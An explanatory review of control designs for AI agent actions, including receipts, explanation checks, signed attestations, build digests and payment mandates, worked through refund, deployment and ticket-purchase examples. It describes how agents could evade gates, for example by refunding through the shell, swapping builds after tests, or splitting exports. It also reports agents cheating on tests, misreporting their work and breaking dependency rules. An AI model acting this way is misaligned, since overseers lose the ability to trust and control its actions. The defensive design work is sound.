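The word-overlap rule would accept the claim about the damaged kettle. If the order record reads "Order 4417 was delivered on 3 March", it contains four of the five words in "Order 4417 was delivered damaged", all but "damaged". The stricter rules would probably accept the claim too, because the order number matches, the claim contains no date, and "damaged" is not on the researchers' list of 23 pairs of opposites, which mostly covers colours and words such as "arrived" and "departed". A language model would be more likely to notice that the record doesn't mention damage, but it accepted about one in eight unsupported claims in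 the test. For facts that decide a payment, reading a named field such as "status" is safer than judging whether a record supports a sentence.

### Documents the agent says it read

The refund package also cites a policy, refunds-v12. The gate must check whether the agent received that version and whether it was still in force. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that records this when it serves a document. Each entry contains the document's address, its version, its author, the times of the last edit and of the access, and a checkpoint number. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the current version of every document in the store.

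If the shop published version 13 at 9 a.m. and the store served version 12 at 2 p.m., the gate can send the refund to review. The agent's program can't hide this by writing "refunds-v13" in the package, because the gate checks the store's own record. The record shows what the agent received, but not whether the model used it.

ContextNest protects the history of each document with a hash chain:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ : content digest : version number : editor : time of edit)

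Changing the text, editor or date of version 12 changes its digest and every later one. But someone with write access could change the policy and recompute the whole chain, so the gate or an auditor needs an independent copy of a recent digest. The store can require a second person to approve each new version, but by default it approves new documents automatically.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested the danger of old versions by adding outdated copies of six documents and asking a model 30 questions whose answers had changed. The model answered 29 correctly when ContextNest selected documents by type and tag, and 28 when a keyword search covered both current and old versions. In one case, the search returned an obsolete standard and the model confidently gave the old answer. But a search limited to current documents led to only 27 correct answers, so outdated copies explain little of the difference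 between the methods. The test shows that an outdated copy can cause a wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

ContextNest stores instructions for fetching live data, and the agent carries them out. The order lookup therefore still needs a receipt from the program that runs it.

### False results and missing receipts

A receipt can be genuine even if the tool's output is false, for example because a courier scanned the wrong parcel. A compromised order server could also deliberately return a false answer, which Maxwell notes would produce a validly signed false receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt, so that a compromised runtime can't invent the service's reply. The gate would still rely on the service's data.

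Tool calls that bypass the runtime leave no receipt. Suppose the support agent can run shell commands. It could issue a refund by contacting the payment service from the shell. If the gate treated the missing receipt as evidence that no refund had happened, it would approve a second one. The gate should instead request the refund history from the payment service and require a receipt for the response.

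Rhodes and Kang (2026) argue in *Proof of Execution* that a trace is complete only if the component that executes calls is the only one with the tools' credentials. An agent without the payment key can't issue a refund from the shell, so every successful refund has to pass through the component that makes receipts. Fatmi's gate requires the same restriction on credentials, so a shop that has adopted it for approvals also gets more complete receipts. The restriction doesn't cover activities that need no credentials, such as reading a local file or a public web page. To detect those, the shop would have to record what the agent's program does at the operating system level.

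## Checking an agent's stated reasons against the server's own records

The refund package also contains statements that don't come from any tool call. The agent writes that the refund is within policy and rates its own request as low risk. No receipt covers these statements, and the gate can't check whether they reflect what led the model to its decision. But several of them concern facts in the shop's own records, such as the policy in force and the refund limit.

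*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which the agent fills in a form with fixed fields and the gate treats each field as an unproven claim. Ordinary code compares the claims with the server's records, so how convincing the explanation sounds doesn't affect the result. The form leaves out the model's chain of reasoning, which can contain private data and is hard to check.

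### Which record each claim is compared with

One of the server's records is an intent certificate, a short-lived note of what the user asked for and the limits that follow from it. For the refund on order 4417, the comparisons would look like this:

| Claim | Example | Server record | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The customer wants a refund | Intent certificate | Deny |
| Tool | issue_refund | Tool registry and the tools permitted for this request | Deny |
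| Effect | Order 4417, up to 80 dollars | The actual request (the payload) and the certificate's limits | Deny; review if the agent left the amount out |
| Policy basis | The refund rule and the permissions it needs | Current policy | Deny for a wrong rule; review for a missing one |
| Risk | Low | The server's own rating of the tool | Review if the agent's rating is too low |
| Uncertainty | Low | None | Not compared; "high" leads to review |
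| Untrusted sources used | The customer's PDF and its digest | The server's record of untrusted content the agent received | Deny |
| Evidence | Digests of the certificate, policy and payload | Current digests | Deny if out of date; review if missing |

The form also has room for a short summary in the agent's own words, which has no effect on the verdict.

Some of these rules are strict. If the shop published version 13 of its refund policy this morning and the agent cites the digest of version 12, the gate denies the request even if the refund rule is the same in both.

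### The rule for amounts

For amounts, the gate checks two inequalities:

payload amount ≤ claimed amount ≤ authorised amount

The claimed amount is a ceiling. An agent that claims "up to 90 dollars" and then requests 80 has kept within its own description. Suppose the shop authorises refunds of up to 100 dollars:

| Payload | Claim | Authorised | Verdict on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 100 | Match |
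| 80 | 50 | 100 | Deny: the agent requested more than it described |
| 80 | 120 | 100 | Deny: the claim goes beyond the limit |
| 800 | 800 | 100 | Deny: the claim is accurate, but the refund is too large |
| 80 | None | 100 | Review |

The same rule applies to lists of fields. If an agent claims it will change a customer's phone number but its request also changes the address, the gate denies the request.

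The authorised amount comes from the intent certificate, which Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in more detail in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a new entry for 23.50. The certificate sets a limit just above that, so a payload of 2,350 fails. The server derives the certificate only from the user's authenticated message, not from attachments or tool results, so a hidden instruction in a PDF can't raise the limit. A certificate can also only narrow what the existing policy permits, so a customer can't authorise a 500-dollar refund just by demanding it.

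The customer's message about order 4417 doesn't mention an amount, so the shop has to get one from somewhere else. It could use the 100-dollar policy limit, but the 80 dollars in the order record would be a tighter limit, and a claim of 90 dollars would also fail.

### Explanations can tighten a decision but not loosen it

Each comparison has one of four results. A match counts as allow, a hard contradiction as deny, and a milder mismatch or an unknown as review. The gate takes the strictest result, then combines it with two other verdicts, again taking the strictest:

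final verdict = strictest of (existing permissions, explanation check, effect controls)

Effect controls are safeguards around the action itself, such as requiring a draft before a payment. If the agent's permissions don't cover refunds, even a flawless explanation won't get one approved. If the agent claimed 50 dollars but requested 80, the request is denied even when it passes every other check. An explanation can therefore cause a denial but can't overturn one, so an agent gains nothing by writing a better explanation than the facts support.

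The agent rated the refund as low risk. If the shop's registry lists refunds as medium risk, the gate uses the registry's rating and sends the request to review. It doesn't deny the request, because the action may be fine even if the agent underestimated its risk. If the registry lists refunds as high risk, the request goes to review no matter what the agent wrote.

Leaving out an untrusted document has a harsher result. Suppose the server recorded that the agent received a PDF from the customer. If the agent's list of untrusted sources is empty, the gate denies the refund, even if the PDF was just a photo of a broken kettle and the agent forgot to list it. An agent that lists the PDF passes this comparison even if it followed a hidden instruction in the file, because the comparison only checks disclosure. The form has a field for whether a source influenced the agent, but Zhu and Wang give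 it no weight because the server can't check it.

When the server can't supply a fact, for example because the service that stores risk ratings is down, the gate treats the comparison as unknown and sends the request to review. If it accepted the agent's rating instead, every outage would disable the check, and an attacker who could cause an outage could disable it on purpose. Comparisons that don't need the missing fact still apply, so if the agent named the wrong tool, the gate still denies the request.

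A request under review can become a draft but can't run. When a person approves the draft, the gate has to load the current facts and check the request again, much as Fatmi's gate does. Otherwise, someone could approve a refund that was valid an hour ago but that a colleague has since paid.

### Tests with written scenarios

Zhu and Wang first tested the check on 136 scenarios that they wrote themselves. They took eight types of task, such as creating an expense or deleting a record, and wrote one correct and 16 faulty versions of each. Of the faulty versions, 96 contained a hard contradiction and 32 a milder problem. The full check gave the specified verdict in all 136 scenarios and allowed none of the 96 contradictions.

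The second test connected the check to OpenPort, a system for controlling agents' access to tools. Its 68 scenarios, drawn from four types of task, included 48 hard contradictions, 16 milder cases and four correct requests. The full check stopped all 48 hard contradictions and let the other 20 requests through, as intended. Every request that got through became a draft, so no action ran. Checking an explanation usually took less than a third of a millisecond.

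Both tests also included weaker checks, to show what the additional comparisons contribute:

| Check | Contradictions allowed, of 96 | Contradictions that reached a draft, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 | 48 |
| Correctly filled-in form | 55 | 44 |
| Claims compared with the payload | 35 | 28 |
| Full check | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the second column are higher because they include requests sent to review. Requiring the correct format did little, since a false claim can be correctly formatted. Comparing the claims with the payload helped more, but it missed cases where the two matched and both went beyond what the user had asked for.

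The perfect scores show only that the code follows its specification, because the expected verdicts came from that same specification. If Zhu and Wang had overlooked a kind of attack, it would be missing from both the code and the scenarios, and the score would still be perfect.

### Tests with language models and borrowed attacks

A third test examined whether language models can fill in the form. Four models each attempted 12 tasks twice, for 96 attempts. In four of the tasks the action was not allowed, so the right verdict was deny however well the model explained it. Each model then received feedback and tried again, for another 96 attempts. In a further 32 attempts, the model had to repair an explanation that the researchers had deliberately broken. An attempt succeeded if it led to the expected verdict.

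| Model | First attempt | After feedback | Broken explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 7 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 71 of 96 | 66 of 96 | 19 of 32 |

The totals don't show that Nemotron and DeepSeek failed for different reasons. Nemotron usually produced text that the software couldn't parse. DeepSeek got the expected verdict every time it replied, but many calls to it failed on the provider's side. More calls failed in the second round than in the first, which accounts for four of the five successes lost after feedback. Qwen wrote every explanation correctly from scratch but could rarely repair a broken one.

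None of the out-of-bounds actions received an allow verdict. But the prompt gave the models the server's current facts and the exact digests to cite, so the test mainly measured whether they could copy information into a form. When Zhu and Wang ran the saved explanations through a later version of the checking software, 56 verdicts became stricter and the totals changed to 70, 65 and 17.

The last test borrowed its structure from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Zhu and Wang paired four ordinary banking tasks with three attacker goals to make 12 attacks. The full check denied all 12, but even the weakest check allowed none of them, because the banking tools were high risk and always required review. The test used no model and left out the details of each tool call, such as the amount. It therefore shows that the full check can turn a review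 into a denial, not that it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed.

That change could still matter, because people often approve what they are asked to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for automated approval. But if the shop's reviewers behave similarly, denying a request protects the shop far better than sending it to them for review.

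All four tests assumed that the intent certificate was right. In Zhu and Wang's certificate study, three language models wrote the certificates and often made mistakes. They recognised the general type of request in 73 to 85% of cases, but identified the right records and ranges in only 18 to 58%. Across 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the gate accepted 40 drafts that exceeded the user's request, although none ran. In 24 of the 40, the certificate's limit on the amount was missing or too weak. None of the 108 trials with legitimate requests finished without review, and only 36 got as far as a draft. A shop can avoid many of these problems by having ordinary code take the refund limit from the order record.

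Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests of the explanation check because the code and detailed results are not public. Both researchers work for Accentrust, which also maintains OpenPort (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *OpenPort Protocol*), and they disclose this as a potential competing interest. They also list what they have not tested, including attackers who adapt to the check, human reviewers and the second decision after an approval.

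### What the explanation adds

If the server already knows the limit and can see the payload, it could compare the two directly and skip the explanation. This is effectively what happened in the AgentDojo test, where every explanation described its payload truthfully and the denials came from comparing the payload with the certificate.

Zhu and Wang reply that a contradiction in the explanation is an additional warning, even when the agent has permission to act. They also point out that a valid certificate doesn't show whether the agent disclosed the untrusted documents it used. The check leaves a compact record of which claims matched, failed or could not be resolved, so an investigator can later see why the gate refused a request. They accept that the method creates no new facts and is most useful where a company already has good records.

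A direct comparison of the refund's payload of 80 with the limit of 100 finds nothing wrong. If the agent claimed 50, the explanation check denies the refund, and it should, because the mismatch shows that something has gone wrong. The model may have mixed up two orders, or a compromised program may have raised the amount after the model wrote its claim. But the check misses a lie that is consistent across the claim and the payload. An attacker who controls both can make them agree, and an agent that writes both will often be consistent.

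Independent evidence suggests that such contradictions are rare and that agents that cheat often say so in their stated reasons. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) made coding agents declare a type and a reason for each shell command, then compared the declared type with what happened to the files. An agent contradicted itself if, for example, it declared a command "read-only" and the command changed a file. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, where the tests conflict with the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open-weight models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The automatic comparison found a contradiction in three of those 49. Human readers found that the agents openly described the cheating in their written reasons in 44, including those three. One agent explained that it was replacing a formula with a fixed table of expected answers to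 get past the tests.

The comparison was limited because agents did most of their cheating through file-editing tools, which didn't require them to declare a type. The experiment also didn't penalise honesty, unlike the training that taught Baker and colleagues' model to stop mentioning its cheating. Still, the free text was the most informative part of these explanations, and Zhu and Wang's standard set-up ignores it. Their design does let a company use such fields to make decisions stricter, so an admission in the agent's summary could trigger a review of the request, just as one in the model's reasoning can.

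Giving the text to a language model that decides whether to approve the action is riskier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks coding commands after seeing only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision. When the company tried including those messages along with tool results, the model became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The agent can't persuade Zhu and Wang's code, which only compares fields. A gate could also use the free text by first reaching a verdict without it, then giving the text to a second model that can only make the verdict stricter.

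Working out what the user authorised is still a problem when the agent's account is hidden. Anthropic's model missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The same difficulty produced weak certificates in Zhu and Wang's trials. For the refund, the gate can easily check the amount against the order record, but the shop has no record of whether the kettle arrived broken, so the gate needs evidence of that from someone other than the agent.

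## Requiring signed evidence from independent sources

For the broken kettle, that evidence could be a damage report signed by the courier. The shop's rule would require the support agent to obtain one before the gate considered any refund for a broken item. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) applies this idea to high-risk actions in general. The agent can plan freely, but it can take such an action only with unforgeable attestations from separate, authoritative sources.

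Salfeld-Nebgen calls the gate the Zero-Trust Action Hub. In computer security, "zero trust" means that a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the company's own network. The proposal contributes a way to combine existing tools, such as signatures, fixed policies and tamper-evident logs, and an argument for combining them.

### Why evidence and not reasoning

Institutions already check evidence before allowing people to do dangerous things, without needing to know what those people are thinking. A pharmacist filling a prescription for a strong drug can check the doctor's licence and the patient's allergies without knowing how the doctor reached the diagnosis. A finance officer who wants to send a large payment needs an invoice and a colleague's signature, however good the officer's reasons are. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that agents should face the same kind of check at the moment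 they act.

Requiring signed evidence from independent sources avoids several problems with relying on a model's reasoning. Most leading models don't expose their raw reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't mention a hint that had changed its answer. A test result from an independent service doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its motives. An approval gate that ignores reasoning also gives nobody an incentive to train the agent to make its reasoning look good.

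Some evidence suggests that fixed rules block attacks that get past a model's judgement. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested a gate that checks each tool call against a written policy, and offered attackers a $5,000 bounty. Attackers talked the model into misbehaving 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. Those figures don't show how many legitimate requests the restrictive policy would have blocked, and a policy that blocked everything would also have stopped every attack.

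Required evidence reproduces only part of what keeps doctors and finance officers in line, because they can also lose their licences or jobs, and an investigator can question them later. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes a similar point about software, where the usual controls assume that the author stays with the change. After an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask about the change.

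Under the proposal, the hub can also decide on evidence alone while a separate monitor reads whatever reasoning is available. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning, so a company that ignored the reasoning would lose a useful way to detect cheating.

### Deploying a new refund service

Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is software deployment. Suppose the shop's coding agent has fixed a rounding error in the program that calculates refunds, and wants to put the new version into production. The process goes like this:

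1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub records this and issues a random intent identifier, here 9f3c.
2. The agent passes 9f3c to three services, which handle tests, code review and security scans.
3. Each service makes its own check and signs a statement that contains the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
4. The agent submits the three statements to the hub.
5. For each statement, the hub checks that the right service signed it, that it carries 9f3c and that it hasn't expired. The hub also checks that no required statement is missing.
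6. The hub applies a fixed policy to the contents. The shop might require that all tests passed, that a reviewer approved the change and that the scan found no serious flaw.
7. If the policy allows the deployment, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission for it, and logs the decision.

The identifier serves as the gate's one-time number, and the expiry time limits how long the agent can hold on to a statement.

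| What the agent submits | Result |
|---|---|
| Last week's test result | Refused: wrong identifier, and probably expired |
| A current security scan from another deployment | Refused: wrong identifier |
| Tests and scan, but no code review | Refused: incomplete |
| A test result that the agent has edited | Refused: invalid signature |
| A current test result with 9f3c, for a different build | Allowed |

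An agent might also use the same approval twice, for instance to deploy the new version again after the shop has withdrawn it. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a one-time number doesn't prevent this by itself. The system also has to mark the permission as used, in the same indivisible step as the action. In their small test program, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded in each of 100 trials.

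### The build missing from the test result

The test-service statement printed in the proposal reports that the tests passed and gives the coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests exercised. It doesn't say which code the service tested. For the shop, such a statement might look like this:

```
{"intent": "9f3c", "source": "test-service",
 "tests": "passed", "coverage": 87, "expires": "14:30"}
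```

Suppose the agent sends build A to the test service, and it passes. The agent then corrects a typo, producing build B, which has a new bug. It asks the hub to deploy B under 9f3c. The signature is genuine, the identifier matches and the statement is still fresh, so the hub deploys a build that nobody has tested. A dishonest agent could do this on purpose, but it could also easily happen by accident. One of the agents that Yang and colleagues studied reported a fix as healthy after checking the previous version.

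The identifier ties the test result to a request, and nothing ties it to a build. To close the gap, the intent record and the test result both have to name the build by its digest:

| Intent record | Test result | What the hub can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the refund service | Tests passed | Nothing about the build |
| Deploy build B | Tests passed | Which build to deploy, but not which one passed |
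| Deploy the refund service | Build A passed | Which build passed, but not which one the agent declared |
| Deploy build B | Build A passed | The builds differ, so refuse |

The service has to compute the digest from the files it tests. If it copies a digest the agent supplies, the agent can submit one build for testing and give the digest of another. The hub must also deploy by digest, because someone can move a label such as "latest" to another build.

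Existing tools work this way. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open standard for signed statements about software, requires each statement to list the digests of the items it covers. With Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, a person or service signs the digest of a container image after a test or scan, and a deployment gate verifies these signatures before it lets the image run. However, a digest doesn't show when the scan took place. A clean scan from last year would still match the image, even if researchers have since found a flaw in one of its components. The shop therefore needs the identifier and expiry time as well as the digest.

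Code reviewers read source code, but the hub deploys a finished build, which has a different digest. The hub therefore also needs a statement, signed by the system that made the build, that links the two digests.

### Files that the approved digest doesn't cover

Even the right digest may not cover everything a deployment uses, because the deployment often reads settings, such as the new program's permissions, from other files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 20 public software projects, in which 542 commits (saved changes) altered at least one file that the approved process reads. In 296 of those commits (54.6%), the approved file itself was unchanged, so checking its digest would not have detected the change.

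One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose projects that spread their instructions over several files, so the rate would be lower for simpler ones. In a local copy of one project, Hossen lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero by editing a single line of a settings file. The check still passed because the approved policy file hadn't changed.

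Approving a complete snapshot of the project and running exactly that snapshot solves the problem for a single deployment. A standing approval, such as permission to deploy every night, needs a list of the files that matter instead, because any edit to the project would end an approval tied to the complete snapshot.

Agents do not reliably list the files that an approval record must cover. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce approval records covering the necessary files. The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of 62 usable runs, and 59 records covered everything required. But in 16 runs on one deployment, the agents chose five different sets of files. Two records left out all 42 files that defined the cloud resources, and nothing in those records showed the omission. Hossen recommends that the approval gate compute the digest itself and take the file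 list from the deployment tool or from a reviewed file in the project.

### Mistaken and compromised sources

Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an attesting service can be wrong or compromised. Requiring three attestations doesn't remove this risk, because each covers a different fact. If the security scanner misses a flaw, the test and review attestations don't correct the mistake. The hub needs a second source for the same fact to catch such a mistake.

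*RAILS* (2026), a design for settling payments between companies and agents, ranks evidence by who produced it and puts the agent's own report last. In its example, a company hires an agent to fix a bug and forbids it from adding outside software without permission. The agent adds some anyway and reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." The evidence includes a signed approval from a human reviewer, so a gate that required only a review would have accepted the work, but the project's list of dependencies shows the violation.

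A coding agent can also influence a service without access to its key. If the agent can edit the tests, the test service may accurately report that they passed even though they are worthless. Some of the agents that Bobadilla and colleagues studied cheated to pass tests, so the shop should keep at least some tests where the agent can't read or change them.

Attackers have obtained valid signatures for malicious software. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, reports that attackers compromised 84 package files from a widely used collection in May 2026. They ran their code inside the legitimate build process and used its signing identity. The signed statements correctly named the source project and the build process, so checking those names would not have exposed the attack.

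SLSA's main defense is a build system that keeps signing credentials out of reach of the code it builds. Independent parties can also rebuild the software from source and compare the results, but this works only if the same source reliably produces the same build. In this case, a simpler check could have blocked the malicious packages. The runs that published them had ended in failure, so a gate could have rejected them by requiring a successful run. SLSA warns, however, that an attacker with full control of a build could avoid leaving such a clue.

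### Facts that change before the action

A statement can be true when a service signs it but become false later. Short expiry times reduce this risk, but facts can still change before the statement expires. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that checks the facts again immediately before the action. Agents can change cloud systems only through this broker. It accepts certificates from the approval system described in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026). That system ties each action to digests of its evidence and to a policy version.

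The broker compares the facts at approval with the current ones:

distance(relevant facts at approval, relevant facts now) ≤ permitted change

In one example, an agent gets approval to open a network port for part of the company's network. Someone then shuts down that part, so the broker refuses the request. For the refund service, the relevant facts might include which version is running now, since a colleague could have deployed another fix in the meantime.

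The broker also handles withdrawn approvals. Each certificate contains the current value of a shared counter, and raising the counter cancels every outstanding certificate. The broker refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds, so a cancelled certificate could still pass for a few seconds. If the broker can't refresh its copy, it refuses all requests. After approval, the broker creates a temporary credential for the action. On Amazon's cloud this credential lasts at least 15 minutes, so limits on what it can do matter more there than its expiry.

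He and Yu built and tested their broker on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Salfeld-Nebgen presents only a proof of concept, with examples from deployment and medical prescribing, and does not measure how well it works. Nobody yet knows how many harmful actions the hub would stop or how many useful ones it would delay.

### The cost of collecting evidence

Checking the evidence should be quick. Uchibeke's gate took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, although it didn't have to collect attestations from several outside services. Producing the evidence takes much longer, since a full test suite can run for an hour and a human reviewer may not reply until the next day.

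Many companies already test and review software changes before deployment, so signing the results adds little to the cost. But for an 80-dollar refund, a courier's inspection could cost more than the kettle. The shop might reasonably accept a customer's word for small refunds and require a damage report for those above 200 dollars.

Requiring more sources also gives a legitimate action more places to stall. If the security scanner is down, the hub blocks even an urgent fix. He and Yu keep emergency access for people, separate from the agent's route and with its own authorisation and records. Salfeld-Nebgen sees the main open problem as deciding which actions need signed evidence from independent sources and what evidence to require, and considers this more a matter of judgement and accountability than of technology.

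### Permitted steps toward a harmful goal

An agent can split a forbidden action into steps that each pass. If the shop requires special approval to export more than 100 customer records, an agent could export 90 at a time until it had them all, with genuine attestations for every export. The hub can limit totals, such as 100 records per agent per day, because it logs earlier decisions. But someone has to anticipate the pattern, and an agent that spreads the work over several accounts or weeks may stay below each limit.

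A single permitted action can also serve the wrong goal. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* ties evidence to a declared intent, but the declaration records what the agent proposes, which may differ from what the user wanted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a gate can verify whether an action follows the rules but can only estimate whether it matches the user's intent, because nobody can observe that intent directly. A user's complaint is good evidence that the agent misunderstood, but it usually arrives after the action. The hub can get a signed statement from the user beforehand, setting out what the agent may do.

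## Signed user instructions in agent payments

Payment companies have developed signed statements of this kind in detail, because a seller often deals with an agent that somebody else runs. In the refund on order 4417, the shop runs the agent and can look up the customer's original message. If a ticket seller receives an order for two tickets at 920 dollars from a customer's own shopping agent, it has no such message to look up and has only the agent's word that the customer wanted the tickets.

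If a customer disputes a charge an agent made, the seller has nothing to show the bank. The agent may have misunderstood the customer, or the customer may regret the purchase, and the seller can't see the conversation that would settle it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces that click with a mandate, a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

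### Roles and mandates in AP2

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker. They divide the work among five roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, puts the order together and carries out the purchase |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what the agent wants to do and obtains approval |
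| Merchant | Supplies the order, checks that the agent may place it and delivers the goods |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment methods and releases one for a purchase; often a digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment belongs to the order and takes the money |

One company can fill several roles. The trusted surface is the only role that must not use a language model. It could be a screen in a banking app, a browser or a phone's operating system, or a part of the shopping agent's own app that runs on ordinary code.

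There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and the card network, if one is involved. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed one authorises a specific order at a specific price.

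A user who is present sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates directly. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases made while the user is absent. For these, the user approves open mandates in advance and the agent signs the closed ones later.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes the earlier version, in which the user signed a goal in free text, such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10". A person or a language model has to judge whether an order fits such a goal. Version 0.2 instead defines conditions with fixed fields, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted merchants, and requires that ordinary code check them.

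### Two concert tickets with the user absent

One of AP2's examples is a user who wants two tickets to a concert as soon as they become available, close to the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars. With an invented price of 920 dollars, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent tells the user what it has understood and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays both. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with the user's private key. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
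3. The user leaves. When sales open, the agent puts two tickets in a cart, and the ticket seller signs the order with its own key.
4. The agent's program writes the closed mandates and signs them with the agent's private key.
5. The user's wallet, acting as credential provider, receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that 920 dollars is within the limit and releases a payment token.
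6. The seller receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that the order is the one it signed, and tests the order against the user's conditions.
7. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order and takes the money. The seller and the processor each sign a receipt.

Digests hold these documents together. Both closed mandates contain the digest of the seller's signed order, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different order. Each closed mandate also contains a digest that ties it to its open mandate. Simplified, the open payment mandate might look like this:

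```
{
  "type": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 100000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Example Tickets"]},
    {"type": "payment.reference", "checkout": "digest of the open checkout mandate"}
  ],
  "agent_key": "the agent's public key"
}
```

The maximum is 100000 because AP2 defines this field in whole cents, but the documentation's example for the field gives a maximum of 100.50, and its example for a separate budget field is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If the agent's program and the wallet read such a number differently, the limit could be wrong by a factor of 100 even though every signature is valid.

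The limit also applies to each payment separately. A faulty agent could buy two tickets from one seller and two more from another, keeping each order under 1,000 dollars. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection of the first attempt, but allows wallets and card networks to refuse repeats without requiring them to. Since the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, the wallet should enforce the rule rather than the agent. Aviv and colleagues make it a security requirement that an open mandate covers several purchases only if its terms allow them.

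### Who signs for the user

The seller can rely on a user's signature only if it has reason to believe that the key belongs to the user. AP2 offers two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer that the seller trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface uses the credential's key to sign mandates. The same credential works with many agents.

The second arrangement is simpler, but the user has no key. The company that provides the agent shows its own approval screen and then signs the mandate with its own key. AP2 requires the company to keep this key where the agent can't reach it or use it without the approval screen. That meets the condition for a signature to count as evidence against the agent's account, but the seller depends on the company for proof of what the user approved. If the user says the screen never appeared, the main evidence that it did comes from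 a company that may be to blame.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a credential format that begins with the party that supplies the user's card. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes three layers for a purchase in the user's absence:

| Layer | Signed by | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider, such as the user's bank | The user's email address, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
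| 2 | User's device | The user's conditions and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The final order for the merchant and the final payment for the card network, as separate documents | About 5 minutes |

The card network has the bank's public key and uses it to check layer 1. It then checks layer 2 with the key in layer 1, and layer 3 with the key in layer 2. An agent that the user never authorised can't produce a valid third layer. If the user is present, layer 2 contains the final order and payment and is valid for about 15 minutes, and no third layer is needed.

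The chain would reveal a lot about the user if everyone could read all of it, so Verifiable Intent and AP2 both use selective disclosure. Suppose the concert-goer permits three ticket sellers. For each one, software combines the seller's name with a random value, called a salt, and computes a digest of the result. The user's key signs the three digests, not the names. When the agent buys from one of the sellers, it reveals that seller's name and salt. The seller recomputes the digest and checks that it is in the signed list, which shows that the user approved that seller. The other two names stay hidden, because without their salts the seller can't test guesses by hashing them. The seller could still count the digests, so AP2 lets the trusted surface add fake ones.

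The payment side only needs to know that the payment matches an order, so it receives the order's digest instead of details such as which concert the user is attending. AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that includes a random value, so that two identical orders have different digests. Otherwise, someone could collect the digests of common orders and use them to look up what people had bought.

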